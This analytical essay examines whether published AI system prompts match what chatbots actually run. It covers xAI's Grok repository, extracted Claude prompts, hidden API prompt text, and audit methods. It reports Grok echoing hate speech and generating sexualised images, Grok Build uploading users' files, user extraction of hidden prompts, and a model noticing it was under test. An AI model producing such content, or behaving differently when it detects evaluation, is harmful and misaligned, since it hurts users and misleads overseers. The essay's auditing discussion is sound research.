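| Political claims | Do "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if well substantiated | "You are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" |
| Other people's words | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Understand the tone, context and language of the post, and reflect them |
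| Manner of reply | Don't mention these instructions unless someone asks directly | Reply like a human, be engaging, and don't repeat the post |

The first pair is similar, though only the line on GitHub required evidence. The other pairs are quite different, and xAI's explanation depended mostly on them. According to xAI, Grok was instructed to match the tone of the posts it was answering and to be engaging, so it went along with any hate speech already in the thread. Musk had said something similar on 9 July, when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

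On 12 July Willison added a correction to his earlier guess, after failing to find the first of these lines in the published history. So anyone who had checked the repository every day and trusted it would have blamed the wrong lines. They might also have recommended the wrong fix, since deleting the "politically incorrect" line would have left in place the instructions to copy the tone of extremists.

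If the line on GitHub was the problem, Grok should have been offensive wherever politics came up, whereas if xAI is right, the worst replies should have been in threads that were already vile. The exchange with the Steinberg account fits xAI's explanation fairly well, but Engadget also reports Nazi references in some replies that nobody had prompted, which fits less well.

xAI's statement is itself only the company's word, and there is one thing it can't explain. In the days before the scandal, Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominate the big Hollywood studios and that critics link this to progressive themes in films. The Verge dates this reply to between Musk's announcement on Friday and the new lines on Sunday evening, so it came at least a day before the faulty update. Belanger notes, citing NBC News, that Grok had previously described claims of Jewish control of Hollywood as antisemitic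 myths. Something may already have changed by that weekend. xAI may have put Sunday's lines into use before posting them, or the improvement that Musk announced may have involved new weights or other instructions. It's also possible that Grok just gave a different answer to a differently worded question. Whatever happened, it had not made Grok loyal to its owner, because on the Saturday it was blaming Musk's and Trump's budget cuts for deaths in the Texas floods.

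It is also unclear how long the repository was inaccurate. If xAI retired the three lines before it opened the repository on 16 May, the published history had no reason to include them, and the repository was wrong for only 16 hours. If Grok was using them in June, the repository was incomplete for much longer. xAI called the lines deprecated but gave no date, at least in the passages that Engadget quotes.

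Willison proposed that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, and he called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job". Automation would help when someone forgets to update the repository. But by xAI's account, these lines came from code elsewhere in the system, not from an edit to the prompt, so a script that copied the current prompt file to GitHub could have missed them. To include them, xAI would have had to publish the final text that its software sent to the model.

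### What xAI still deserves credit for

Defenders of publication can reply that xAI was disclosing more than any large rival except Anthropic. If ChatGPT had started praising Hitler, there would have been no published prompt to blame, rightly or wrongly. xAI also quoted the instructions it blamed, which it hadn't done in May, and put the X bot's new prompt on GitHub.

xAI continued to publish fixes that month. When it emerged that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI added an instruction against this to the published prompt. According to The Decoder (2025), a developer commented beside the instruction that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The developer was unusually candid in acknowledging that the prompt was not the whole problem.

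Dated prompts also help researchers study Grok over time. The New York Times put political questions to Grok under successive prompts between May and July 2025, and The Decoder summarises the results. After the July prompt changes, Grok reversed its answer on political violence and claimed that the left had been associated with more incidents since 2016. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mainly on government and the economy, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The Times would have had a harder time connecting the shift to anything xAI did without the changes on GitHub. But pairing answers with posted prompts assumes that the posted text was in use, and for the X bot it was not during at least 16 hours of that period.

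The mismatch did come to light because xAI had published its prompts, which is the best point in its favour, but the repository alone would not have exposed it. Willison could find the missing line only because xAI had quoted it. Had xAI said nothing after 8 July, GitHub would have shown a suspicious line added on Sunday and removed on Tuesday night, and most people would have considered the matter closed. Unlike OpenAI's secrecy, which left people ignorant of ChatGPT's prompt, xAI's repository gave them a wrong answer that they had good reason to believe.

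People who read the repository at about the same time disagreed about its contents. In mid-July, MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported that xAI still wanted Grok 4 not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI seemed to have removed that instruction. Perhaps they looked on different days, or opened different files, since xAI keeps a separate prompt for each product. BusinessGhana also described the line about media bias as new, though it had been on GitHub in some form since 6 July, which makes it a bit more likely that they opened different files.

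### The repository since November 2025

In its November 2025 findings, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of the prompts used across its Grok products, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. "Regularly" was fair at the time, though "full" was generous after July. The releases were about to stop, or had already stopped. A September 2026 copy of xAI's GitHub page shows the date 18 November 2025 beside the prompt repository. That is slightly earlier than the December 2025 given in the 2026 edition of the institute's index, but it agrees with what Belanger found in January 2026.

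xAI updated several of its other GitHub repositories in August and September 2026, including its code for the X feed. The prompt repository had 66 open issues and 27 proposed changes from the public waiting for an answer. The *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, rated xAI's responsiveness in the repository as "Inactive" in May 2026, though the same page still describes the repository as actively updated.

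By April 2026, when Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish its chat prompts, xAI had not updated its files for about five months. The latest model in the Future of Life Institute's lists of the repository's contents is Grok 4. xAI has since released Grok 4.5, which it promotes mainly for coding. Because the repository has not changed, it can't contain a prompt written for Grok 4.5 or any later model.

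Around the end of 2025, users were getting Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, and one researcher estimated that its X account was producing more than 6,000 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. In *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* (January 2026), Belanger looked for a cause in the safety rules that xAI published on GitHub, which it had last updated two months earlier. The rules prohibited help with sexual exploitation of children and took priority over all other instructions, but the prohibition applied to users who clearly intended such exploitation. The rules also told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to take words like "girl" as a sign that someone was underage.

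Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safeguards for AI products, told Belanger that these rules were easy to get around because users need only hide their intent. Despite his commercial interest, the criticism seems right. It is less clear whether the rules caused the images. Georges acknowledged that he was guessing about how xAI's checks work, and he thought that a model with Grok's training would produce some harmful images even from innocent requests. He mainly recommended separate systems to screen both the requests and the finished images. If xAI had no such screening, that was arguably the more serious failure, and nobody could have learned of it from a prompt.

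In July 2025 xAI said which lines it thought responsible, but in January 2026 it had given no explanation by the time Belanger wrote. X declined to comment to her and had publicly blamed users. Grok generated a statement that xAI had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was fixing them, but xAI had announced no fixes, and a chatbot's output is not reliable evidence of what its company is doing. If xAI later changed Grok's instructions because of the scandal, it did not record the change in the repository.

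xAI has published a prompt since then, for a different product and after a different embarrassment. In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, its coding tool, could upload the entire folder it was run in to xAI's servers, and one user reported losing control of passwords and private documents this way. xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's whole codebase, including its main system prompt. Willison presumes that it was trying to regain trust, much as it had been when it opened the prompt repository in May 2025. He also noted that the code arrived as a single commit, so outsiders can read the prompt as it was on the day of release but not what it had been while the uploads were going on.

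## What published prompts leave out

Even if xAI had kept its repository up to date, readers would still have been missing text. A published prompt can be accurate but make up only a small part of what the model reads. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) gives the best measurement of the gap. In June and July 2026, the researchers gathered 407 system prompts from 62 companies out of four public collections, including Johnson's. Users had extracted or reconstructed most of these texts, but 31 came from Anthropic's own pages, so the researchers could compare an official text with an extracted one for five Claude models.

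### Five Claude prompts, published and extracted

On average the official texts have 3,080 words and the extracted ones 20,215. To find out whether the longer text includes the shorter, Patsakis and colleagues break both into overlapping runs of five words. If *A* is the set of runs in the official text and *B* the set in the extracted text, the containment of *A* in *B* is

C(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

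which is the share of the official runs that appear word for word in the extract.

A text of *n* words has *n* − 4 runs of five consecutive words. For Opus 4.8, the official text has 3,344 words and therefore 3,340 runs, and the extracted text has 24,784 words and therefore 24,780 runs (fewer if some repeat). Containment is 94%, so about 3,140 of the official text's runs also appear in the extracted text.

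Most similarity scores are symmetric, meaning that they treat the two texts alike. The Dice score doubles the number of shared runs and divides by the total in both texts, which gives 6,280 / 28,120, or about 0.22. The Jaccard score, which the researchers also use, divides the shared runs by all the different runs in either text, which gives about 0.13. Both scores are low almost entirely because the extract is more than seven times as long as the official text. Even if the extract included every word of the official text, the Dice score would be only 0.24. Anyone who saw only these scores would wrongly think that the texts had little in common, and might suspect that the extract was fake.

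The remaining 6% is about 200 runs of words. Changing one word can break five runs, so the gap could be a single missing paragraph or about forty small edits. A perfect score is nearly impossible because the official text has a placeholder where the model receives a real date.

| Model | Official words | Extracted words | Containment | Dice score (calculated from the other columns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
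| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% | 0.29 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% | 0.08 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% | 0.22 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% | 0.22 |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% | 0.23 |

Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have the same Dice score, although the extract for 4.7 is missing about a quarter of the official runs and the extract for 4.8 is missing almost none.

The researchers do not explain the 38% for Sonnet 4.6. They say they flag it instead of averaging it in, but their overall mean of 76% includes it. The other four pairs average 86%. The extract may be inaccurate, come from a different date, or be one of the versions that Anthropic uses in other chats and doesn't publish.

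The official and extracted prompts also differ in subject. On average, safety text makes up 34.5% of the official prompts but 8.9% of the extracted ones, while text about tools and how to use them makes up 17.1% of the official prompts and 57.2% of the extracted ones. Someone who had read only Anthropic's pages would think that Claude's instructions are mostly about safety, when most of the words seem to be about using tools.

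Anthropic seems to leave some safety text out of its published prompts, as well as the tool text. By these averages, an official prompt has roughly 1,060 words on safety and an extracted one roughly 1,800. Safety takes up a smaller share of the extracted prompt because that prompt is so much longer. The researchers describe the extra 17,000 words as tool and protocol material, but by their own percentages only about 11,000 are. The rest must be about other things, such as formatting or memory, unless the sorting was wrong.

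The sorting was sometimes wrong. A simple program put each paragraph into one of eight categories according to its vocabulary, so a paragraph about both safety and search counted entirely as one or the other. When the researchers checked 48 of its decisions, they judged 35 correct, but they did this check by keyword too, without independent human readers. Four of the six paragraphs they checked under "tool" belonged there, as did four of the six under "safety". Errors of this size can't explain the difference between extracted and official prompts. If a third of the extracted tool text were something else, the remaining 38% would still be more than double the share in official prompts. The researchers also ran a standard readability program over all 407 prompts and found that the proportion of difficult words fell from around 30% in short prompts to 15% in the longest. Repetitive tool instructions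 would produce this pattern, and the result doesn't depend on the sorting program.

The bigger weakness is that nobody outside Anthropic has verified the extracts. High containment is good evidence only for the part of an extract that matches the official text. Someone could paste in the published prompt, add 20,000 invented words, and score 100%. The extracts also probably come from chats with many features switched on, whereas the published version is for chats without web search. For a user who has turned most features off, the published prompt may leave out far fewer than 17,000 words.

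All five pairs come from one company because the four collections contain no comparable archive from any other. Until November 2025, xAI's repository could have supplied some official texts for Grok, and a similar comparison for Grok would be worth making.

The study measures words, which are a poor guide to influence. It includes the caveat that "a single sentence can carry decisive policy weight", and it does not test how any of the texts affects behaviour. It does count the lines that companies had emphasised with words such as NEVER or CRITICAL. Of 4,725 such lines in the whole collection, 639 concerned tool use and 56 concerned harmful content. So the most emphatic instructions are mostly of the kind that Anthropic leaves out, but that doesn't make them the most important, since a rule about file paths, for example, may have no effect on a conversation about grief.

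Omitted text also makes it harder to interpret the changes between versions. The official Claude Sonnet prompts change by an average of 1,319 words from one release to the next, counting additions and deletions, compared with 15,049 in a series of extracted Claude prompts. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the extracts gained 16,946 words, including 10,262 about tools. If Anthropic did rewrite that much, Willison's comparison of the two published prompts covered a small part of what changed that day. But the researchers warn against treating the extracted series as a production history, and they seem to be right. When Willison got Opus 4.7 to list its tools, he thought the list was the same as for 4.6, which is hard to reconcile with more than 10,000 new words about tools. The person who made the later extract may have had more features turned on.

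### Tool descriptions, and the code behind them

In May 2025 Willison went through a fuller copy of the Claude 4 prompt, which someone known online as Pliny had extracted, and counted 6,471 tokens of unpublished instructions on web search alone. Many are about copyright. Claude was to quote its sources at most once per reply, in fewer than 15 words, and never to include song lyrics. In a sample conversation, someone asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" for a daughter's birthday party, and Claude offers an original ice-princess poem instead.

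That closely resembles the blue hedgehog banner that Anthropic published sixteen months later. A parent who encountered the refusal in 2025 would not have found the example or the rules around it in Anthropic's archive.

Other instructions in the extract affected how much work Claude did. If a request included a term such as "deep dive" or "comprehensive", Claude was to make at least five tool calls. Two people could ask much the same question, and one could get a quick answer while the other had a long wait. They could not have learned why from the published prompt.

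A tool description is what the company tells the model about a tool, and it may not match what the tool's code does. In the Claude 4 extract, Anthropic listed the software libraries that Claude could use when it built small web applications and added in capitals that no others were available. Willison knew this was wrong because he had run such applications with another library. Claude could therefore have told a user that something was impossible when it would have worked. A tool can also fall short of its description. By April 2026, Claude's tools included one for fetching weather. If that tool returned yesterday's forecast, Claude would repeat it, and a reader could not detect the error from the prompt and the tool description.

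Even an accurately extracted prompt would not include every tool description. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a page of the company's Russian documentation, contains the published English prompt for that model. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that the tool list it can see is partial. Claude must search for other tools, such as those for the user's location or calendar, and may say it lacks an ability only if the search finds nothing. If Claude wrongly tells someone that it can't read their calendar, the cause may be what that search returned.

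The same prompt requires Claude to read instruction files, which Anthropic calls skills, before it creates or edits a document. These files are a better place than the prompt to look for the reason Claude's slide decks all looked alike.

### Other versions of the same prompt

Anthropic admits that many chats use unpublished versions of the prompt, and these may contradict the published one rather than only add to it. In the official Opus 4.8 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it has no access to the company's documentation. If someone asks about message limits, Claude should say that it doesn't know and give the address of the support site. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an anonymous comparison of two extracted prompts, contains nearly the opposite instruction. It has Claude search the documentation for such things as message limits and answer from what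 it finds.

The extracts are unverified, but they match what one would expect from a version written for chats with web search on. If they are accurate, the same model could respond to the same question with a support link in one chat and an answer in another. Someone who checked the published prompt to explain the answer would find an instruction against giving it. That would be worse than finding no relevant text, because the published prompt would support a wrong explanation.

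Web search can't explain every difference between versions, since Anthropic says that only "some chats" with search off use the published text. It doesn't say what the others use or why. One possibility is that Anthropic runs experiments. Software companies routinely test a change on a fraction of their users before releasing it to everyone, and a company could do this with a prompt or a new snapshot of the model. Claude might then end every reply to one person with a question and never do so for another person with identical settings. Anthropic's wording is compatible with such experiments but doesn't confirm them.

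### Values that software fills in

The date placeholder in Anthropic's published prompts shows that the model gets a date, but not how the software determines it. If the software used the time zone of a server in California, Claude might tell a user in Auckland that a shop was open even though a public holiday had already begun there.

xAI's prompt files are more informative in this respect, because xAI publishes them as templates, with conditions that readers can follow. The code that decides whether a condition is true, or what text goes into a gap, is still elsewhere, and xAI blamed code outside the prompt file for the July 2025 scandal.

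Software also adds the user's settings to the prompt. Claude users can select a writing style, such as Concise or Formal, and in the Claude 4 extract Anthropic told the model that the style's instructions would arrive in a labelled block. Someone who chose Concise months ago and forgot might complain that Claude had become curt. Anthropic seems to have foreseen this, since it told Claude to mention the style if the user appeared frustrated.

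The published prompts for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both end with a separate block, labelled as a tone preference, that contains one sentence about keeping replies reasonably concise. The block looks like a slot that could hold a different sentence for other users, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

### Search results and memories

A retrieval system's ranking determines which few pages, out of billions, the model receives about a subject. In the Claude 4 extract, Anthropic does not name the search engine, which Willison believed was Brave. If a parody site ranks first for a query, Claude may present the joke as fact, as Grok did when it gave its surname as "MechaHitler".

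Publishing the ranking method would help only a little, because web pages change daily and the same search may give different results a week later. But chatbots usually show links to their sources, so users can often check the retrieval step without the company's help, which makes it easier to investigate than most of the other omissions.

Memory is the one omission that no company could reasonably correct. Suppose a user once asked Claude for a vegetarian menu because a friend was coming to dinner. Months later, Claude may leave meat out of every recipe because of a private note that is in no other user's input. Anthropic could publish its instructions on what to remember, which would at least show whether Claude should have made the note, but the notes themselves have to stay private.

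### Classifiers that add text, and routing to another model

Anthropic names more reminders than it used to without publishing their text. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026), from the Indonesian documentation, lists one about long conversations that was not listed for Opus 4.8. Anthropic adds it to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. A user who finds that Claude becomes stiffer after fifty friendly messages could be noticing the effect of this reminder, although a very long input can change a model's behaviour by itself.

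Asking Claude is not a reliable way to find out what a published prompt leaves out. In the Opus 4.8 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to attribute its behaviour to the system prompt or to internal mechanics, on the grounds that users can't see these things and that such remarks replace its actual reasoning. That is reasonable as manners, but it makes Claude's explanations of its behaviour less useful as evidence. The instruction is not in the November 2026 prompt for Opus 5.

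A classifier can also change which model replies. The Opus 5 prompt includes a notice that some users may have selected Claude Fable and received an answer from Opus 5 instead. Anthropic's safeguards redirect questions on certain topics, such as cybersecurity, to Opus 5, the less capable model. Anthropic says the safeguards are deliberately cautious, sometimes catch harmless requests, and are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

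This disclosure is generous, but it appears on a page that the affected user has little reason to open. Someone who chose Fable 5.1 and got a strangely weak answer would look at the Fable 5.1 prompt, even though the answer probably came from Opus 5 running under its own prompt. Fable 5.1's published prompt has the long section on lyrics and characters, and the November prompt for Opus 5 has nothing like it. Claude is popular enough that even 2% or 3% of sessions would be a great many conversations.

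### Sampling settings

Sampling settings control how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. The most important is the temperature, *T*. If *pᵢ* is the probability of word *i* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* it becomes

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*)

If the model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and a bad alternative 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, so the bad word appears about once in 17 tries instead of once in five. Temperature is a number in the company's software, separate from the input *c* and the weights *θ*, so a company could make its chatbot noticeably more erratic without changing either.

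A published prompt doesn't reveal the chatbot's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, because that number isn't part of the text the model reads. If a company raised the temperature on Monday, users might report on Tuesday that the chatbot had become unpredictable, but comparing the two days' prompts would not explain why. Outsiders could still detect the change if they had asked the same question many times both before and after it.

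### Text added to API calls

Even developers who write their own system prompt through the API may not see all of the model's instructions, because companies add text there too, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Willison's *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (2025) reproduces the extracted text, in which OpenAI tells the model that other software may need to process its output. The text also sets the desired "oververbosity" at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 and gives a value of 64 for something called "Juice". When Willison asked GPT-5 for its oververbosity setting without mentioning a number, it answered about 3 out of 10.

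*TO OPENAI*, an angry post on the company's developer forum, contains a similar text, also dated 15 August 2025. This version also instructs the model to avoid heavy formatting, such as tables, unless someone explicitly asks for it. A developer whose product stopped producing tables might have found no explanation in the product's own prompt.

OpenAI seems to have gone further later. In another forum thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer posted what purports to be the text for GPT-5.2. Its rules on tone require the model to engage warmly, use no emojis unless asked, and never open with phrases such as "Great question". The "Juice" value is down to 25 at what the developer describes as the lowest reasoning setting, so the number probably controls how much the model reasons before it answers. A company that wanted a cold, clinical assistant for a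 laboratory would be working against a default it had never seen. OpenAI does tell the model to give way to developers' explicit instructions, but developers are unlikely to override a rule they don't know about.

The hidden date has caused trouble for people who test models. In *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in simulations, gave GPT-5 mini a scenario set on 10 August 2026. The model noticed that its system date was 17 September 2025 and proposed asking whether it should simulate the later date. Andon Labs objects that a model may behave differently when it knows it is in a simulation, so the results may not carry over to real use. Andon Labs' own instructions to the model would not have explained why it noticed.

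xAI's equivalent is the set of prefixes that the Future of Life Institute lists among the contents of its public repository. *Grok API*, a page from an unofficial collection of prompts, reproduces what seems to be one of them. It is a short block of safety policies, and xAI gives them priority over the developer's system prompt, which in turn has priority over the user. If a crime novelist's writing app told Grok to refuse nothing and Grok refused anyway, the developer could at least consider this block as a cause, alongside Grok's training. For OpenAI's models, the developer would have only other people's extracts to go on. But xAI's files are too old to tell a developer who uses Grok 4.6 whether the same prefix still applies.

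## Whether outsiders can confirm that the published text is in use

When someone uses Claude's website or the Grok app, the company's servers assemble the prompt, and the user's device sends little more than the question. Outsiders can't see the prompt, so they have to infer it from the chatbot's output. They can check more directly with a program that runs on their own computer, because any instructions it holds have to be sent over a connection they control.

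### Reading what a program sends

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, puts its prompt together on the developer's machine and sends it with each request. A developer who records the request can read the prompt without asking the model for it, which might make it up. But Anthropic doesn't publish a prompt for Claude Code, so there is no official text to check against the recording.

The most detailed public example of the method concerns Grok Build's uploads of users' files rather than a prompt. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, published in July 2026 by a pseudonymous researcher (cereblab, 2026), describes recording the traffic that version 0.2.93 sent from a Mac. Cereblab set the Mac to trust a recording program running on it, so that the program could decrypt the messages, and then routed the traffic through that program. The test folders held fake passwords and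 unique marker phrases, so a marker in the recording showed which file had left the machine.

Grok Build was sending data by two routes. One carried the conversation to the model, including the full contents of any file Grok had opened and any passwords in it. The other carried the whole project to xAI's storage on Google's cloud. In a test with a 12 GB folder of random data, cereblab counted 5.10 GiB going to storage before stopping the recording, and 192 KB going to the model. In another test, cereblab told Grok to reply "OK" and open no files. The program uploaded the project anyway. From the captured upload, cereblab rebuilt a file that Grok had never opened, with its marker intact. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

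The model itself seems to have obeyed the instruction. In a control run with the same instruction, nothing sent to the model contained the unopened file's marker. The code around the model did the uploading, so even a complete and accurate system prompt would probably not have revealed it.

Recorded traffic can also help check what a company tells its customers. After the outcry, xAI announced that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected". Cereblab had switched off the "Improve the model" setting and found that the uploads continued and that xAI's server was still sending the program a setting that allowed them. xAI may have meant a different switch. It then added a privacy command. Cereblab recorded the traffic again and found that the command affected what xAI retained, not what the program sent.

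People can still get such measurements wrong. An early measurement covered only one of the program's processes, so Cereblab at first concluded that the large uploads were failing. A commenter called wetlink, who had confirmed the uploads on a second machine, reported that Grok Build ignored two of its privacy settings. Wetlink withdrew the claim after realising that other values on the test machine had overridden those settings. Both corrected their mistakes by measuring again, but outsiders cannot do this with the Grok app's prompt.

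The bigger limitation is that a recording shows only what leaves the user's machine. xAI stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its own servers. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), which uses the company's newer name, reported that xAI had promised to delete the files it had collected, but customers can't confirm the deletion. For the same reason, a recording of Grok Build's traffic would show the prompt that the program sends, but not any text that xAI's server added before it, as OpenAI's server does with developers' requests to GPT-5.

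An official text to compare with such a recording has been available since 15 July 2026. In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, Willison (2026) located the main system prompt in the code xAI released, along with another for subagents, which are helper copies of the model that take on parts of a task. Only the subagent prompt includes an instruction not to reveal it. Anyone can record a request from the program xAI distributes and check whether the prompt in it matches the published file. A match would be better evidence than anything available for the Claude or Grok apps, though users would have to repeat the check after updates, which wetlink says the program can install automatically.

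The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* adds that the tool can now run entirely on the user's own machine. Someone who runs it with a model they host themselves avoids company servers, but they are no longer testing the service that xAI's customers use.

#### Counting tokens

Developers who use an API can sometimes detect text that a server has added to their input, because the server reports how many tokens it processed. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method on OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models. They sent short messages to 75 endpoints (addresses where providers serve models) and compared the reported token counts with their own. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints. Nine endpoints each reported a constant surplus, the largest of which was 25 tokens, on a small Llama model.

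A surplus of 25 tokens is about a sentence or two that the sender didn't write. But five of the nine surpluses were a single token, which could be a stray space or line break. Wang and colleagues list these as hidden prompts too, which seems generous.

The token count gives the length of the extra text but not its wording. The method also requires the model's tokenizer, which is the set of rules for dividing text into tokens. Tokenizers are public for open-weight models but often not for others. Chat apps generally don't show users a token count.

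### Comparing the published text with extracted copies

The usual check for chat apps is to compare the published prompt with text that users have got the chatbot to repeat. The two largely agreed for most of the five Claude models that Patsakis and colleagues compared. Such agreement suggests that both texts are genuine but does not prove it.

*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audits how well system prompts protect users. Lin, Zhu and colleagues took the prompts of 88 commercial products from six public collections of leaked and officially disclosed texts, and tried to validate these prompts in two ways.

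When asked how they worked, the maintainers of the collections said that they extracted each prompt several times in separate sessions, to see whether the same text came back, and checked that the text was plausible for the product. Repeating the extraction is a sensible precaution, since a model that was making up a prompt would probably produce different text each time.

Lin and colleagues then looked for each product in the other five collections and measured the overlap with a Dice score, counting characters rather than runs of words. They found a second copy for 50 of the 88 products. The best overlap was above 70% for 22 products and above 90% for 12 of those, and eight pairs were practically identical. For the remaining 38 products, they had only the maintainers' word. So 66 of the 88 products, or three-quarters, had no second copy that closely matched the first.

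Lin and colleagues argue that low overlap doesn't mean that a text is fake, and their explanations are reasonable. One collection's copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 has 102,000 characters and another's has 237,000, because the longer one includes the full tool descriptions. That difference in length alone limits the Dice score to 2 × 102 / (102 + 237), or 60%. The two copies of GPT-5's prompt overlap by only 26%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to different dates and different tools. In a few cases the nearest match was a prompt from another generation of the product, such as Grok 2 instead of Grok 1.

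The paper treats high overlap as confirmation and low overlap as a difference in scope or date, so it's hard to see how any text could fail the check. An invented prompt for GPT-5 might also have scored 26%, especially if its author had borrowed standard phrases. Measuring containment instead, as Patsakis and colleagues did, would at least have separated missing tool descriptions from real disagreement.

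High overlap between two collections of leaked prompts doesn't show that each collector extracted the text independently, because both may have copied it from the same place. Collectors presumably read one another's work. Where a company publishes its prompt, both collections may also contain copies of the official page, which would match exactly without showing that the product uses it.

#### Leaks and official texts as each other's witnesses

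Using extracted prompts to confirm published ones can be circular. People trust an extract of Claude's prompt because it contains the text that Anthropic published, then cite the extract as proof that Anthropic is using that text. The argument works only if the extract came from a running chatbot, which the match was supposed to establish.

If someone posts an extract before the company publishes its prompt, and the two match, the extract can't have been copied from the official page. Collections of extracts would therefore be much better evidence if they recorded when each contributor obtained each text. A company can also confirm an extract itself, as happened in February 2025, when Babuschkin confirmed the line that users had found in Grok's instructions. No official prompt had been published at that point, so users couldn't have copied the line from one.

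A prompt extracted from a chatbot may not be the one in use, even if many sessions produce the same text. Willison thought Grok 4 Heavy might have been reciting the regular Grok 4 prompt from a search. If so, the extracted text would have closely matched the prompt in xAI's repository whatever instructions Heavy was running on, and a new session would probably have produced the same text.

Willison raised only the possibility of search, but training could have the same effect. Published prompts are on the public web, where companies get much of their training data, so a model may have memorized an earlier one. Models can recite long texts from their weights, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with its training document.

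An extractor can partly guard against both problems. Turning off web search, in products that allow it, removes the first. Concentrating on passages newer than the model's training data reduces the second. Anthropic published Opus 4.7's prompt about three months after the model's knowledge cutoff, so if the model recites a passage that first appeared there, it probably didn't learn the passage from the web. Anthropic could still have used the passage in a later stage of training, but that is unlikely for most of the published rules because they are so mundane.

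Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain their texts are the versions that companies currently use. They also point out that products with better protection against extraction are probably missing from the collections. Extracts have generally been more useful for exposing text that a company had not published than for confirming text that it had, because an unexpected line gives reporters something specific to ask the company about.

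### Statistical tests on ordinary replies

Another approach is to compare a chatbot's ordinary answers, rather than what it recites, with those of a system whose contents the tester knows. The best-known version addresses a slightly different problem. Many companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and their customers want to know whether they are getting the original model or a cheaper, compressed copy.

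Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the company's API and to a copy of the model that the tester trusts, collects several replies from each, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution. Their preferred measure of similarity, *k*, is the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. If *r* and *r′* are replies from the reference copy and *a* and *a′* are replies from the API, the distance between the two systems is

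D = E[*k*(*r*, *r′*)] + E[*k*(*a*, *a′*)] − 2 E[*k*(*r*, *a*)]

where E is the average over many pairs of replies to the same prompt.

Suppose two reference replies agree at 8 positions out of 50 on average, two API replies also agree at 8, and a reference reply and an API reply agree at only 5. Then D is 8 + 8 − 2 × 5 = 6. If the systems were identical, all three averages would be about the same and D would be close to zero. To find out whether 6 could be chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as high as 6, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

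In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected about ten replies per prompt. The test detected a range of changes, such as compressed weights and hidden watermarks, with a median power of 77.4%, so it missed the typical change in more than one try in five. It could also detect small amounts of extra training, and it almost never confused models from different families. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to commercial services and found that 11 of 31 endpoints for four Llama models differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

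Testers can use the same comparison to investigate a prompt, an approach known as prompt membership inference. They keep the model fixed and give the reference copy the prompt in question. If the service's replies are statistically indistinguishable from the reference replies, that is some evidence that the service uses the prompt. For a Claude prompt, the reference would have to be Anthropic's own API with the published text in the system prompt, since nobody outside the company can run the weights.

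#### What a single space did

These tests can't easily distinguish a change in the weights from a change in the text that the model reads. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with five small open-weight models by changing only the system message. They compared each model without a system message to the same model given a single space, a stock sentence telling it to be helpful, or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens.

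Wang and colleagues tried four tests. The first was the one from Gao and colleagues. The second, a rank-based test, takes one reply per prompt from the service and about 100 from the reference model, has the reference model score them all, and checks whether the service's reply falls at a random place in the ranking. According to *DiFR* (2025), which describes both tests, they verify only that replies are consistent with the reference model's distribution. The third was an adapted version of LLMmap, a tool for identifying models. The last was Wang and colleagues' own, AgentProv, which disregards wording. It offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three ways of sending an email, and records which one it picks.

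| Test | What it compares | Single space | Stock sentence | 50-token prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing, from Gao and colleagues | Wording, position by position | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
| Rank-based test | How likely the reference model finds the wording | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| LLMmap, adapted | General content of the replies | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
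| AgentProv, from Wang and colleagues | Choice of tool | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 |

Model equality testing classified three of the five models as different when the system message was a single space rather than omitted, although the weights were the same. Some models' templates insert a default prompt when the developer omits the system message, so in those cases the space may have replaced a whole sentence.

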